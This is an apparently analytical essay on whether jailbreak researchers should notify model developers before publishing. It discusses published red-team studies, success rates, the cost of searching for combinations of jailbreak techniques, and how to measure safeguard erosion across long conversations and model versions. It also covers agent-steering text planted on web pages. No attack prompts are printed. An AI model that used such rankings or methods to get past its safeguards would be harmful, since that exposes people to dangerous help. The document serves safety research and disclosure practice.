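A report could show a developer whose staff have read the literature that a particular version of their model, on a particular date, failed on a stated share of requests when someone used a technique from that literature. The staff can't get that from the older papers, because a technique's success against one model is a poor guide to its success against the next.

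An earlier published attack had raised the success rate on an open model from 1% to 87%. When Polyakov and Kuznetsov tried the same general approach on GPT-5.4, none of their 50 attempts worked. An engineer who relied on the earlier paper would have expected GPT-5.4 to have a serious problem, but it seems not to have had one.

The results of their own attack were just as hard to predict from knowledge of the technique. They ran it on ten OpenAI models, making between 154 and 175 attempts on each. Six of the models never failed. The other four failed on between 1.7% and 14.9% of attempts, and model size didn't explain the difference, since the much larger GPT-5.4 failed where GPT-5-mini never did. Even for GPT-5.4 alone, the failure rate depended heavily on the test. It was 1.7% in this survey, 24% on a set of 20 requests from a public benchmark, and 100% on the five requests they had used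 to develop the attack.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about updates in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*. They write that a new version of a model may respond quite differently to the same prompt, and that attacks can become obsolete.

Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that attacks they had found on earlier versions of Grok often worked on later versions with very little change, although they didn't measure this systematically. If this is common, a developer that knows its last model was weak in some respect can reasonably suspect the new one without being told. But its engineers can do much more with a reproducible failure than with a suspicion.

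The fact that the benchmarks are public is an even weaker reason not to give notice. A developer can learn from a benchmark which harmful requests people are likely to test, but not how its model responds when someone combines those requests with an attack. Polyakov and Kuznetsov's 24% came from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks that Alotaibi and Ahmed also used. HarmBench requests sent directly to GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 0%, so a developer that ran the benchmark without an attack would have seen the model refuse everything and learned nothing about the failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed may only mean that vendors know their models are *capable* of giving these kinds of harmful help. That is surely right, but it is equally true of any jailbreak, including the new ones that they would report.

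Knowing about a class of weakness doesn't protect a developer from each instance of it, either. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, studied text that an attacker plants on web pages to steer the AI agents that read them. This isn't a jailbreak, but the attack is very well known, and companies offer detectors for it. One detector let through 54% of the ordinary attack texts and 100% of a new variety that Zendel and colleagues wrote. Another let through 16% of the ordinary texts and 78% of the new ones. With no detector in place, the two varieties steered agents about equally often, 66% of the time for the old and 60% for the new. These results show that people can know a kind of weakness well enough to build a product against it and still miss most of the examples that someone brings them. They don't show that developers are ignorant about published techniques, since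 the variety was new.

Probably the most reasonable defence of the premise is that the developer *ought* to know. It has the papers, the model, and far more computing power than an outside researcher. It could run every published technique against every new version before release, and would then have nothing to learn from her email.

The argument that published techniques need no notice concerns what a diligent developer would know, but the actual developer may be less diligent. Its logs contain the researcher's successful requests, but quite possibly nobody there has looked at them. Various vendors changed their services after CERT/CC's jailbreak reports in 2025, so a report can evidently prompt a developer to act even when the kind of weakness is familiar.

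The premise is much more plausible for old models, a case that none of these researchers mentions. Some of the versions that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested were old by the time they published, including a GPT-4o-mini from July 2024 and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. A company may have stopped working on a two-year-old model, and a report about it would then be mostly of historical interest. That excuse doesn't apply to the newer models they tested, such as Grok 4.1.

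### Whether withholding the prompts is enough

Owiredu-Ashley withheld his prompts because exact copies could give "operational uplift" to adversarial users. This is sensible, but it fits badly with his reason for not giving notice. If the exact wording would help an attacker, the published literature didn't already contain everything of value, and the developer could have used the wording too.

He might answer that a working prompt only saves people effort. It spares an attacker an afternoon of trial and error, but a company's engineers can easily do that work themselves. That is fair, but the engineers would first need to know that this model and this type of request were worth testing, and nobody had told them.

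The researchers differ in what they gave to the public and what they gave to developers:

| Researchers | Released to the public | Held back from the public | Given to developers before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, scores, conversation logs without the attack prompts, and a model trained to write attacks | Attack prompts, and two of the five test objectives | Nothing |
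| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Code, strategy library and starting prompts | The full set of successful attacks | Nothing, though vendors can ask for the attacks that worked on their models |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | The paper and its results | The trained generator and its data, except for approved academic research | Not stated |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Results, and prompt templates with the harmful content removed | Full outputs, except on request for legitimate research | Full technical details, results and templates |
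| Kanwat | Code, benchmark and a partial defence | Nothing stated | A report of the attack |

Two of the rows show a problem with relying on what a researcher withholds. Owiredu-Ashley keeps his attack prompts secret, but he lists a model that can write similar ones among the things he releases. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that people can use their code to generate their own collections of attacks. The code needs one graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and in the runs for which they kept records, the typical test request took 24 queries. An attacker with a gaming computer would therefore lose little by not having the original collection.

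The developer can run the code too, but it gets the code on the same day as everyone else. Notice could have given it a head start at most, but for a service that runs on the developer's own servers, even a couple of weeks may be enough to block the attacks that work best.

Success rates can also help attackers. Someone who reads that one model resists an attack and a related model doesn't will know which one to target. Alotaibi and Ahmed also rank the strategies that worked best against each family of models. They warn that the rankings depend on their own system, and that they didn't keep the counts needed to say how large the differences were. Even so, the rankings are information that the earlier papers didn't contain. They are more useful for choosing an attack than for understanding one, and they save attackers work they could have done themselves.

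None of this means that Owiredu-Ashley or Alotaibi and Ahmed should have published their prompts. Researchers can withhold a prompt from the public and still send it to the developer in a private report, as Polyakov and Kuznetsov did when they gave OpenAI complete templates and printed redacted ones.

Responsive disclosure provides some of the benefit of advance notice, since a vendor who asks would get better material than many bug reports contain. But a vendor gets this help only if someone there comes across the paper, notices that it covers one of their models, and writes to Alotaibi and Ahmed, by which time the attack code is already public. Alotaibi and Ahmed could have written first with little effort. They put the number of providers at seven, and although their list of models appears to include more, emailing them all would still have taken only a short afternoon.

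### When notice is owed

The remaining premise is the moral claim that researchers owe notice only when somebody would learn something new from it. Most people in software security would probably accept something close to this. Nobody expects a researcher to tell a vendor about a flaw the vendor has already announced.

Suppose a mail server's vendor fixed a flaw two years ago, the details are now in textbooks, and a researcher finds that the flaw has come back in the latest version. The vendor would certainly want to hear, because the flaw is well known but its return is not. A published jailbreak technique that works on a new model is a fairly close parallel, though not an exact one, because the vendor had once removed the flaw completely and the model's developer may never have removed the weakness.

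Publicity may even make notice more urgent. CERT/CC tends to publish sooner when attackers are already using a flaw, because waiting no longer keeps it secret. People who want to misuse a technique published a year ago have had a year to learn it. That is a good reason to skip the embargo, but it's hard to see how it could justify leaving the developer uninformed.

The argument therefore shows only that prior publication can remove the case for waiting to publish, not the case for notifying vendors. Kanwat drew the same limited conclusion when he reported his attack to five vendors and released his paper without an embargo.

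### What notice costs

Someone who wants to publish without notice can concede all this and still argue that notice isn't worth the delay, because the developer may do nothing useful with what it learns. If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, the developer can't repair the weakness in a few weeks, and writing to it delays the researcher's paper without protecting anyone.

The correspondence also gives the developer some influence over what the researcher publishes. The developer can ask for another month, dispute how she scored the model's outputs, or suggest that she leave out its name. She may find it hard to refuse a company whose API she needs for her next paper. A researcher who knows how software vendors treated private vulnerability reports in the 1990s could reasonably prefer not to contact the developer.

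Negotiating with three large companies is also a bigger burden on someone in Owiredu-Ashley's position than on a security firm that does it for a living. He worked alone and without funding, and he ran 15 conversations because he couldn't afford the 6,000 he had planned.

These drawbacks are real, but nearly all of them come from agreeing to wait or negotiate. A researcher who sends the developer a report, states a publication date and keeps to it hasn't given the developer a veto. The five vendors Kanwat wrote to didn't reply, and this didn't delay him. As far as the paper shows, he lost only the time he spent writing to them.

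His case does support the sceptics in another way. The guards he tested all have open weights, so other companies download and run their own copies, which a vendor can't change by training a better version. Those companies needed to know about the attack, and publication was the only way to reach most of them. Kanwat also released a retrained version of one guard. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on varieties held out of its training, though an automated search that could see the guard's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 test items. Even so, having this imperfect defence in October was more useful to users than five vendors' silence.

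One drawback of giving notice remains even if the researcher never agrees to wait. The developer may block the exact prompts in her report before the paper comes out. Readers who try to check her work will then find that the prompts fail, and the developer can say that it has solved the problem when it has only blocked some examples. This would be especially awkward for a paper whose main contribution is a measurement. She can partly protect herself by recording the version and date of every test, as Alotaibi and Ahmed offer to do for vendors, and by keeping some successful prompts out of the first report so that she can test whether a claimed fix also stops those. But notice is partly meant to lead to such blocking. If a quick filter stops the most dangerous prompts for everyone who uses the service, that may justify making the paper harder to reproduce.

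Another worry is the volume of reports. There are many published techniques and many models, and if everyone who tried a technique on a model sent a report, the people who triage them would have to read thousands of messages saying that a known method still works sometimes. They could easily miss the few that matter among those that add almost nothing. This is perhaps the best practical reason not to make notice automatic, and it favours short reports that combine many results. For their 36 models, Alotaibi and Ahmed would need to send each vendor one message with the results for its own models, rather than one for each successful attack.

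In some cases the researcher would have nothing to add. If the developer has published its own tests of the same technique on the same version, and they show about the same failure rate on similar requests, she can cite those tests and publish. But she should be able to point to them, because an old paper about the technique doesn't show that anyone at the company has tried it on the model she tested.

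## Whether combining known techniques creates something new

Elicitation strategies are general ways of phrasing or ordering requests to draw out behaviour that a model doesn't show by default. Recombination means joining strategies that people have already published separately. It weakens the argument that published techniques need no notice, because the combination may not have been public even though every part was.

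A combination of known techniques can be a secret, like the setting on a three-digit luggage lock. Everyone knows the digits, but not the setting. The lock's secret is a weak one, because a thief can try all 1,000 settings in about an hour. The value of keeping a combination of techniques quiet likewise depends on how long someone else would take to find it.

### The cost of searching

Alotaibi and Ahmed started their automated attack, REPRO, with a library of 58 strategies. The number of ways to choose two or three of them is

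$$\binom{58}{2} = \frac{58 \times 57}{2} = 1{,}653 \qquad \binom{58}{3} = \frac{58 \times 57 \times 56}{6} = 30{,}856$$

These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the search, because some strategies can't sensibly be combined and others can be combined in several orders and with many wordings.

If $k$ of the $n$ triples work against a given model, someone trying them in random order needs $(n+1)/(k+1)$ tries on average to find one that works. The table uses invented prices to show how quickly the value of being told which triples work can fall.

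| Working triples out of 30,856 | Average tries to find one | Cost at $1 a try | Cost at 5 cents a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15,400 | $15,400 | $770 |
| 308 (1%) | 100 | $100 | $5 |
| 3,086 (10%) | 10 | $10 | 50 cents |

A researcher who publishes a working triple saves her readers roughly this much work. If only one triple works, she has given away something valuable, even though all 58 strategies are in the literature. If a tenth of them work, an attacker could have found one quickly without her help. To know which case she is in, she needs the share of combinations that work, which she can't get from the library.

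### The study behind the August statement

FAR.AI has measured that share for four current models, in the research behind Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 statement about "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, including Gleave, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,500 of these, with 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them).

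The test included 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "universal", since a jailbreak that worked only for explosives would qualify.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
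|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

In the August statement, "tens" evidently refers to the random results and "hundreds" to the red-teamer's. At these rates, someone drawing at random would need about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while someone with the red-teamer's judgement would need one or two. The difference comes from knowing which techniques to combine, which a reader can't easily learn from papers that each describe one technique.

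Many of the 385 combinations counted for Grok 4.5 share parts, so they aren't 385 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues point out that ten minor variations on one idea amount to one idea. Their more careful cost estimate allows for this overlap and for the testing an attacker would need to confirm that a jailbreak was reliable. It is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's web summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a much lower figure of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5, presumably a plain average of spending per jailbreak found. All of these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would also need time to build something similar.

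The scoring probably undercounts successes. A reply counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the evaluators had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the results don't measure uplift, which is how much the answers would help someone cause harm.

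If 1,000 random draws find no working combination, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would be 300,000 in a space of 100 million. Each would be expensive to find by this method, so a researcher who published one would save attackers far more money than if she published another for Grok 4.5. The value of keeping the same combination secret can therefore range from almost nothing for one model to thousands of dollars for another.

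Barton-Cooper and Gleave's phrase "publicly available" also needs a small qualification, because the ideas Timm and colleagues used were mostly public but the working versions often weren't. The team took most of their building blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. They usually adapted what they found instead of copying it, because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts. According to FAR.AI's summary, a person could find the parts of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

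Before publishing, FAR.AI nevertheless sent frontier companies an unredacted report so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards, and it privately gave the affected providers full transcripts. The public version leaves out operational details, but governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request them. Timm and colleagues don't say how long the companies had. They tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and FAR.AI announced the results on 29 July, so Grok's developer had those results for at most 16 days before the announcement.

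In its summary, FAR.AI describes every weakness it found as belonging to a known class with existing defences. It evidently thought the developers would still want to know which combinations had got through, even though someone could argue that known kinds of weakness don't need reporting.

### What REPRO found

REPRO is harder to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that it succeeded on 100% of test requests for all 36 models. The median was 24 queries, but that figure comes from 211 logged cases, which cover only four of the models. The mean was 161, and the hardest case took 5,589.

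As Alotaibi and Ahmed say, the 100% figure means that the search eventually succeeded on every request. REPRO kept searching until a judge, another language model, accepted a reply, and the same judge produced the reported success rate. If the judge wrongly accepted a useless reply, the search stopped and the request counted as a success. Timm and colleagues' combinations didn't adapt to the judge's verdicts in this way, which is one reason to put more weight on their numbers.

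Alotaibi and Ahmed compared their judge with GPT-4 and a Mistral model on 365 saved replies. They write that their own judge was stricter in most disagreements, so using either of the others would have raised their success rates. As labelled, their table shows the opposite. Their judge counted 237 of the replies as successes and GPT-4 counted only 189, rejecting 54 that their judge had accepted. The labels may be reversed, but Alotaibi and Ahmed picked the sample so that about 70% of the replies would be successes, which fits the labels as printed. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the replies their judge counted as successes, which conflicts with a claim of 100% success.

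REPRO starts each request with a batch of 24 attempts, so the median of 24 means that the first batch was enough more than half the time. In most runs, though, that batch included attacks that had already succeeded on earlier requests. The strategy library also grew during the work, so models tested later faced an attacker with more strategies. On 50 requests to GPT-4o-mini that apparently started without this help, the median was 66.

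Many of the 36 models were also old, and the 36 included none of the four in FAR.AI's main comparison. REPRO's results are good evidence that an inexpensive program can find working attacks on many models. They are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to find one for a well-defended current model, the kind of model on which FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations all failed.

### Two statements about novelty

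Alotaibi and Ahmed write that REPRO often found "novel combinations absent from the initial library", and that combining techniques exposed weaknesses that would be hard to predict from the individual techniques. Yet one reason they give for not notifying developers is that the strategies came from public literature.

Both statements can be true, because the first is about combinations and the second is about the individual techniques. "Absent from the initial library" is also a weaker claim than "never published", since someone on a forum may well have combined the same techniques before. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report checking whether anyone had. Researchers have a strong incentive to describe their results as new when they list their contributions and as familiar when they discuss the risks, so it would be unfair to single these two out.

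REPRO was tested without recombination in a single run of 50 requests to each of two models. Its success rate fell from 100% to 90% on GPT-4o-mini and from 98% to 90% on Llama 3.3 70B. There were too few requests for either difference to be statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons, but the results suggest that recombination helped mainly with the few hardest requests.

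So their disclosure statement may fairly describe most of what REPRO did. It is least accurate for the few requests that succeeded only through recombination. Developers would most want to hear about those, because their safeguards had blocked everything simpler. The statement also omits the strategies that REPRO's language model invented during the run, which aren't among the 58 and can't have come with a citation.

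The value of Alotaibi and Ahmed's promise to give notice of "previously unreported attack structures" depends on whether they count a new combination of known techniques as a new structure. If they do, REPRO may already have found some. Otherwise, a program that recombines old techniques could run for years without requiring them to give notice.

### Three precedents

People in other fields have had to decide whether a combination of public parts is itself public. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, said he had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government argued that even if much of the material was public, it was dangerous to explain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

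Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner by helping it avoid dead ends. This is essentially the argument that publication can save others the effort of searching.

The case is a poor guide beyond that. Warren also found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so he didn't have to decide how to treat a combination of entirely public parts. No appeal court ruled on the merits, because the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information. A bomb design also stays useful for decades, whereas a developer may be able to block a jailbreak within days. And the government wanted to prevent publication altogether, but a researcher can accept that her combination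 is new, tell the developer, and still publish.

Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), which governs classified information in the US, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not. That connection must itself meet the standards for classification.

The order's last condition is useful here, because three papers may each describe a technique without revealing that the three together defeat a particular model's safeguards on most requests. The rest of the order doesn't carry over, because it applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and relies on trained officials to judge the damage that disclosure would do. An analyst who has all the unclassified items can also sometimes work out the relationship between them by reasoning alone, but nobody can reliably tell whether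 a combination of jailbreak techniques will succeed without trying it, although trying it may take little effort.

Software security has the closest parallel. Attackers often chain several flaws, using one to get into a system and another to gain more control. Each flaw normally gets its own CVE number if it can be fixed independently, but the standard guidance on severity scores lets analysts rate the chain as a whole. In 2021 a researcher known as Orange Tsai showed that three flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, could together let an attacker take it over without a password. Microsoft had patched all three by May. After he explained the chain publicly in August, attackers began scanning for unpatched servers. A chain can therefore be worth reporting even when some of its flaws look minor, and explaining it can help attackers even after the vendor has fixed every flaw.

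The links in a software exploit chain are faults in the product, and the vendor can break the chain by fixing any link it depends on. Published jailbreak strategies, by contrast, are methods of attack, which a developer cannot remove. A model may also refuse every request that uses a single technique but comply with one that combines three. Testing the techniques separately would not reveal this weakness, so the combination is more worth reporting than its parts. However, a developer that blocks one combination may have hundreds left to block, unless it can block a part that many of them share.

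### A test for novelty

The researcher could describe what is new in her finding by asking what someone who had read all the published work would still have to do to reach the same result.

If that person would have to invent something, she has a new technique. This is the easy case, and Alotaibi and Ahmed would presumably agree that it calls for notice. Rewording a published prompt doesn't usually produce a new technique, though a long enough series of changes might.

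A researcher has a new combination if her readers have all the parts but would have to search for the right way to join them. Her records of how many attempts she made give a first estimate of how much searching she would save them. A combination that worked on the third attempt saves them little, but one that took 4,000 attempts saves them a lot, and she shouldn't describe it as public just because its parts were. She should count all her failures, including any from earlier projects that taught her what to avoid. FAR.AI's red-teamer needed very few tries per success, but only because of experience that most readers don't have.

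A finding may also be new only because of its target, when the reader knows exactly what to run but hasn't run it on this version of this model. Timm and colleagues tested the same set of combinations on two versions of Grok. Of the combinations the red-teamer chose, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, though the newer version did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. Someone who relied on the 4.3 results would have been wrong about biology on 4.5.

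The remaining possibility is that the new element is reliability. People may already know that an attack sometimes works on a model, and she may have shown that it works most of the time, or changed it so that it does. Showing this takes more work than getting one success. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need about 103 test requests to be reasonably confident that a jailbreak clears their 75% threshold, assuming that its true rate is 85%. Reliability would matter a great deal to someone who needs a long series of answers and can't tell a good one from a bad one, though it may not matter to someone with a single question.

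A finding can be new in several of these ways at once. FAR.AI had new combinations, new targets and measured reliability, but few new techniques. REPRO had new combinations by its creators' own account and probably some new targets, but its search stops at the first accepted reply, so it can't show that an attack is reliable. If the researcher with the 15% success rate used each technique as published, on a model that nobody had tested in public, only her target is new. If she combined two of the techniques herself, the combination is new as well, and she should tell the developer how many others she tried first.

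## What a report of defence erosion has to show

The researcher's 15% describes one model at one time. She may want to make the stronger claim that its safeguards are getting weaker. Defence erosion is a measured fall in how reliably safeguards hold. The term can mean at least three things, because safeguards might weaken as a conversation goes on, from one model version to the next, or as attackers accumulate published techniques. One failure shows that a safeguard can fail, but to show erosion she also needs a baseline to compare with her result.

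| Claim | What she has to compare | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken within a conversation | Replies late in a conversation, and the same number of attempts made in fresh conversations | Late replies fail no more often than fresh attempts |
| A new version is weaker than the old one | Both versions, with the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge | The difference is no larger than when she tests one version twice |
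| Accumulating techniques weaken a model | One unchanged version, attacked with the techniques public at an earlier date and then at a later date, with equal numbers of attempts | The newer techniques succeed on nothing that the older ones didn't |

Testers can easily forget to include fresh conversations for comparison. A long conversation, like repeated attempts at one request, gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a constant 5% chance of being harmful, about 40% of ten-reply conversations will contain a harmful one. Someone who compared the 5% with the 40% would report severe erosion in a model whose safeguards hadn't weakened.

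### Fifteen conversations

The ADVERSA study is a good example because, according to its title, it measures "guardrail degradation". Owiredu-Ashley gave an attacker model five harmful objectives and ran one conversation of up to 10 rounds for each objective against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models judged each reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). A conversation counted as a failure once at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher.

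Four of the 15 conversations failed, or 26.7%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions from small samples, is about 11% to 52%. Three failed in the first round and one in the second, for a mean of round 1.25. The other 11 conversations reached the last round without failing. There were therefore three failures in 15 first rounds and one in roughly 100 later rounds, the opposite of the pattern erosion would produce. In the conversations that didn't fail, the scores settled towards refusal. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this, calling it "a notable null result".

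The null result is weak too. Only 12 conversations got past the first round, and they probably had the harder objectives, since those with easy objectives had already failed. One failure among 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 35%. The attacker also wasn't very good at long conversations, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages. In trial runs of 30 rounds, it tended to stop pursuing its objective after about 15 and thank the other model for its insights. He shortened the conversations and told it not to do this, but it still declined to write an attack three times, always against Gemini.

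ADVERSA is evidence that some models failed immediately on some requests. Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the developers. He could have told them about those failures, but he had almost nothing to report about erosion.

### Longer conversations

Larger studies have found a decline. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept asking. For conversations of up to six model replies, they generated two alternatives at every step and scored every branch. For conversations of up to 51 replies, they sampled 2,500 per model and request.

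| | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, across the six combinations of model and request | 85–100% | 38–61% | 15–44% |

These rates are per reply, so the decline isn't just the result of more chances to fail. Most of the decline came within the first six replies. Salmani and Lewis also checked whether the simulated user had simply become more aggressive. By the judge's measure, its messages generally became milder while the model's replies got worse, though Salmani and Lewis point out that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim.

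The number of conversations is a bit misleading because they all grew from two requests. The study gives a precise estimate of what happened to those two but little evidence of how common the problem is. Salmani and Lewis relied on a single automated judge, Llama Guard 4, and ran the models themselves, without the filters and monitoring that a commercial service would add. They also didn't send the later messages in fresh conversations, so they can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of those messages' content. They describe the result as weakening under sustained persistence and don't attribute it to length alone.

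Medical studies show a similar early drop. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations, of which 2,915 began with a safe reply. Of those, 61.4% later became unsafe, nearly all at the second turn. But about a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third. Counting only whether a conversation *ever* failed misses these recoveries. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

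A safety score can fall without the model giving more harmful help. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports that models' replies to simulated children often got worse over several turns, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. That may be bad for a child, but the safeguards against harmful content hadn't eroded.

### What OpenAI has already said

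A developer may have acknowledged the general problem before anyone reports it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

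OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so reporting this to OpenAI would tell it nothing new, and an embargo on the general claim would be pointless. But the admission doesn't include a failure rate, a number of messages or a model version, and its only example concerns self-harm. A researcher who measured how often a named version failed on biology requests at the thirtieth reply would still be telling OpenAI something it hadn't said publicly and might not know. The admission also isn't evidence of what other developers know.

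OpenAI has since claimed improvements, which gives her something more definite to test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that, in internal tests in May, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The work covered only those two kinds of case, and OpenAI said it might explore biology and cyber safety later.

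If a researcher found that an updated model still failed on a fifth of long self-harm conversations, and her conversations were comparable to OpenAI's, the result would be evidence against a specific claim. That seems more worth reporting than another demonstration of what OpenAI conceded in 2025.

### From one version to the next

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of model versions. Franco ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests each time. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree for a success to count.

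| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures, out of 15,652 attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Failures among replies, first kind of attack | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Failures among replies, second kind of attack | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is far too large to be chance. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacker model, so a better attacker could account for part of it. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole gap, partly because a stronger attacker should have raised the failure rates for both kinds of attack. Franco puts the gap for the first kind, among attempts that got a reply, at exactly zero, but the results table gives 9.7% against 12.1%. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because the gap for the second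 kind is much larger. Franco concludes, with suitable caution, that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is not. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker on Fable 5, a test that would settle the matter.

Fable 5 often returned nothing, which further complicates the comparison because an empty reply can't be harmful. Franco attributes part of Fable 5's lead to its declining to engage. But for users, a blocked reply may mean the safeguard worked, so it isn't obvious that she should exclude those attempts. She should give the rate of harmful replies with and without them, and say which one she means by "weaker".

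Even the ranking depends on how many of the five judges must vote that a response is a failure. If one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 ranks worst instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also did better than Fable 5 in one important category. Under the first kind of attack, the failure rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. "The new version is weaker" would therefore be a poor summary for anyone who runs a service for children.

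A coarser measure can miss changes like these. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so their count shows no difference between two models that differed clearly under Franco's attacks. Comparing only two versions can also mislead. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between model-written code that works and model-written code that is also secure. For three model families, comparing only the first and newest versions would show the gap narrowing but miss that it had widened in between.

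*SoK* (2026) reports that attacks succeed less often on newer models on average, so the broader trend doesn't suggest that safeguards generally decay. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B still failed up to 63% of the time.

Evidence on accumulating techniques is thinner. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 known attack methods on 12 models and found that success rates mostly fell on newer models. Franco found that a set of older attacks had almost stopped working, with at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts per model confirmed as successful. But both results concern old techniques on new models. To show that accumulating techniques weaken a model, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and let only the techniques change. She can do that with open weights. With a commercial service, she can't be sure that the model has stayed the same, and if she upgrades her attacker between two versions, as Franco did,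 she mixes this kind of erosion with the previous one.

### Differences that aren't erosion

A company can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept one name in continuous use from May 2024 but served several models under it in turn. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. Even a dated name may stay the same when a company adds a filter or rewrites the system prompt.

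Such changes appear to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected unannounced changes across 189 access points monitored hourly for over four months, though nobody could check them against the providers' records. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that its tendency to encourage or resist users' delusions had reversed. They also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat product, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

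To detect a change, she can send a fixed set of requests at the start and end of her study. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple drift statistic, the share of requests on which two versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or refusing. For erosion she also needs the direction. If $b$ requests went from blocked to answered, and $c$ went the other way, out of $n$, then

$$\text{drift} = \frac{b + c}{n} \qquad \text{net weakening} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

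With 200 requests, $b = 34$ and $c = 14$, the drift is 24% but the net weakening is 10 percentage points. Some drift occurs even when the model hasn't changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same model versions gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. If the old version is still available, she should therefore run it twice before comparing it with the new one.

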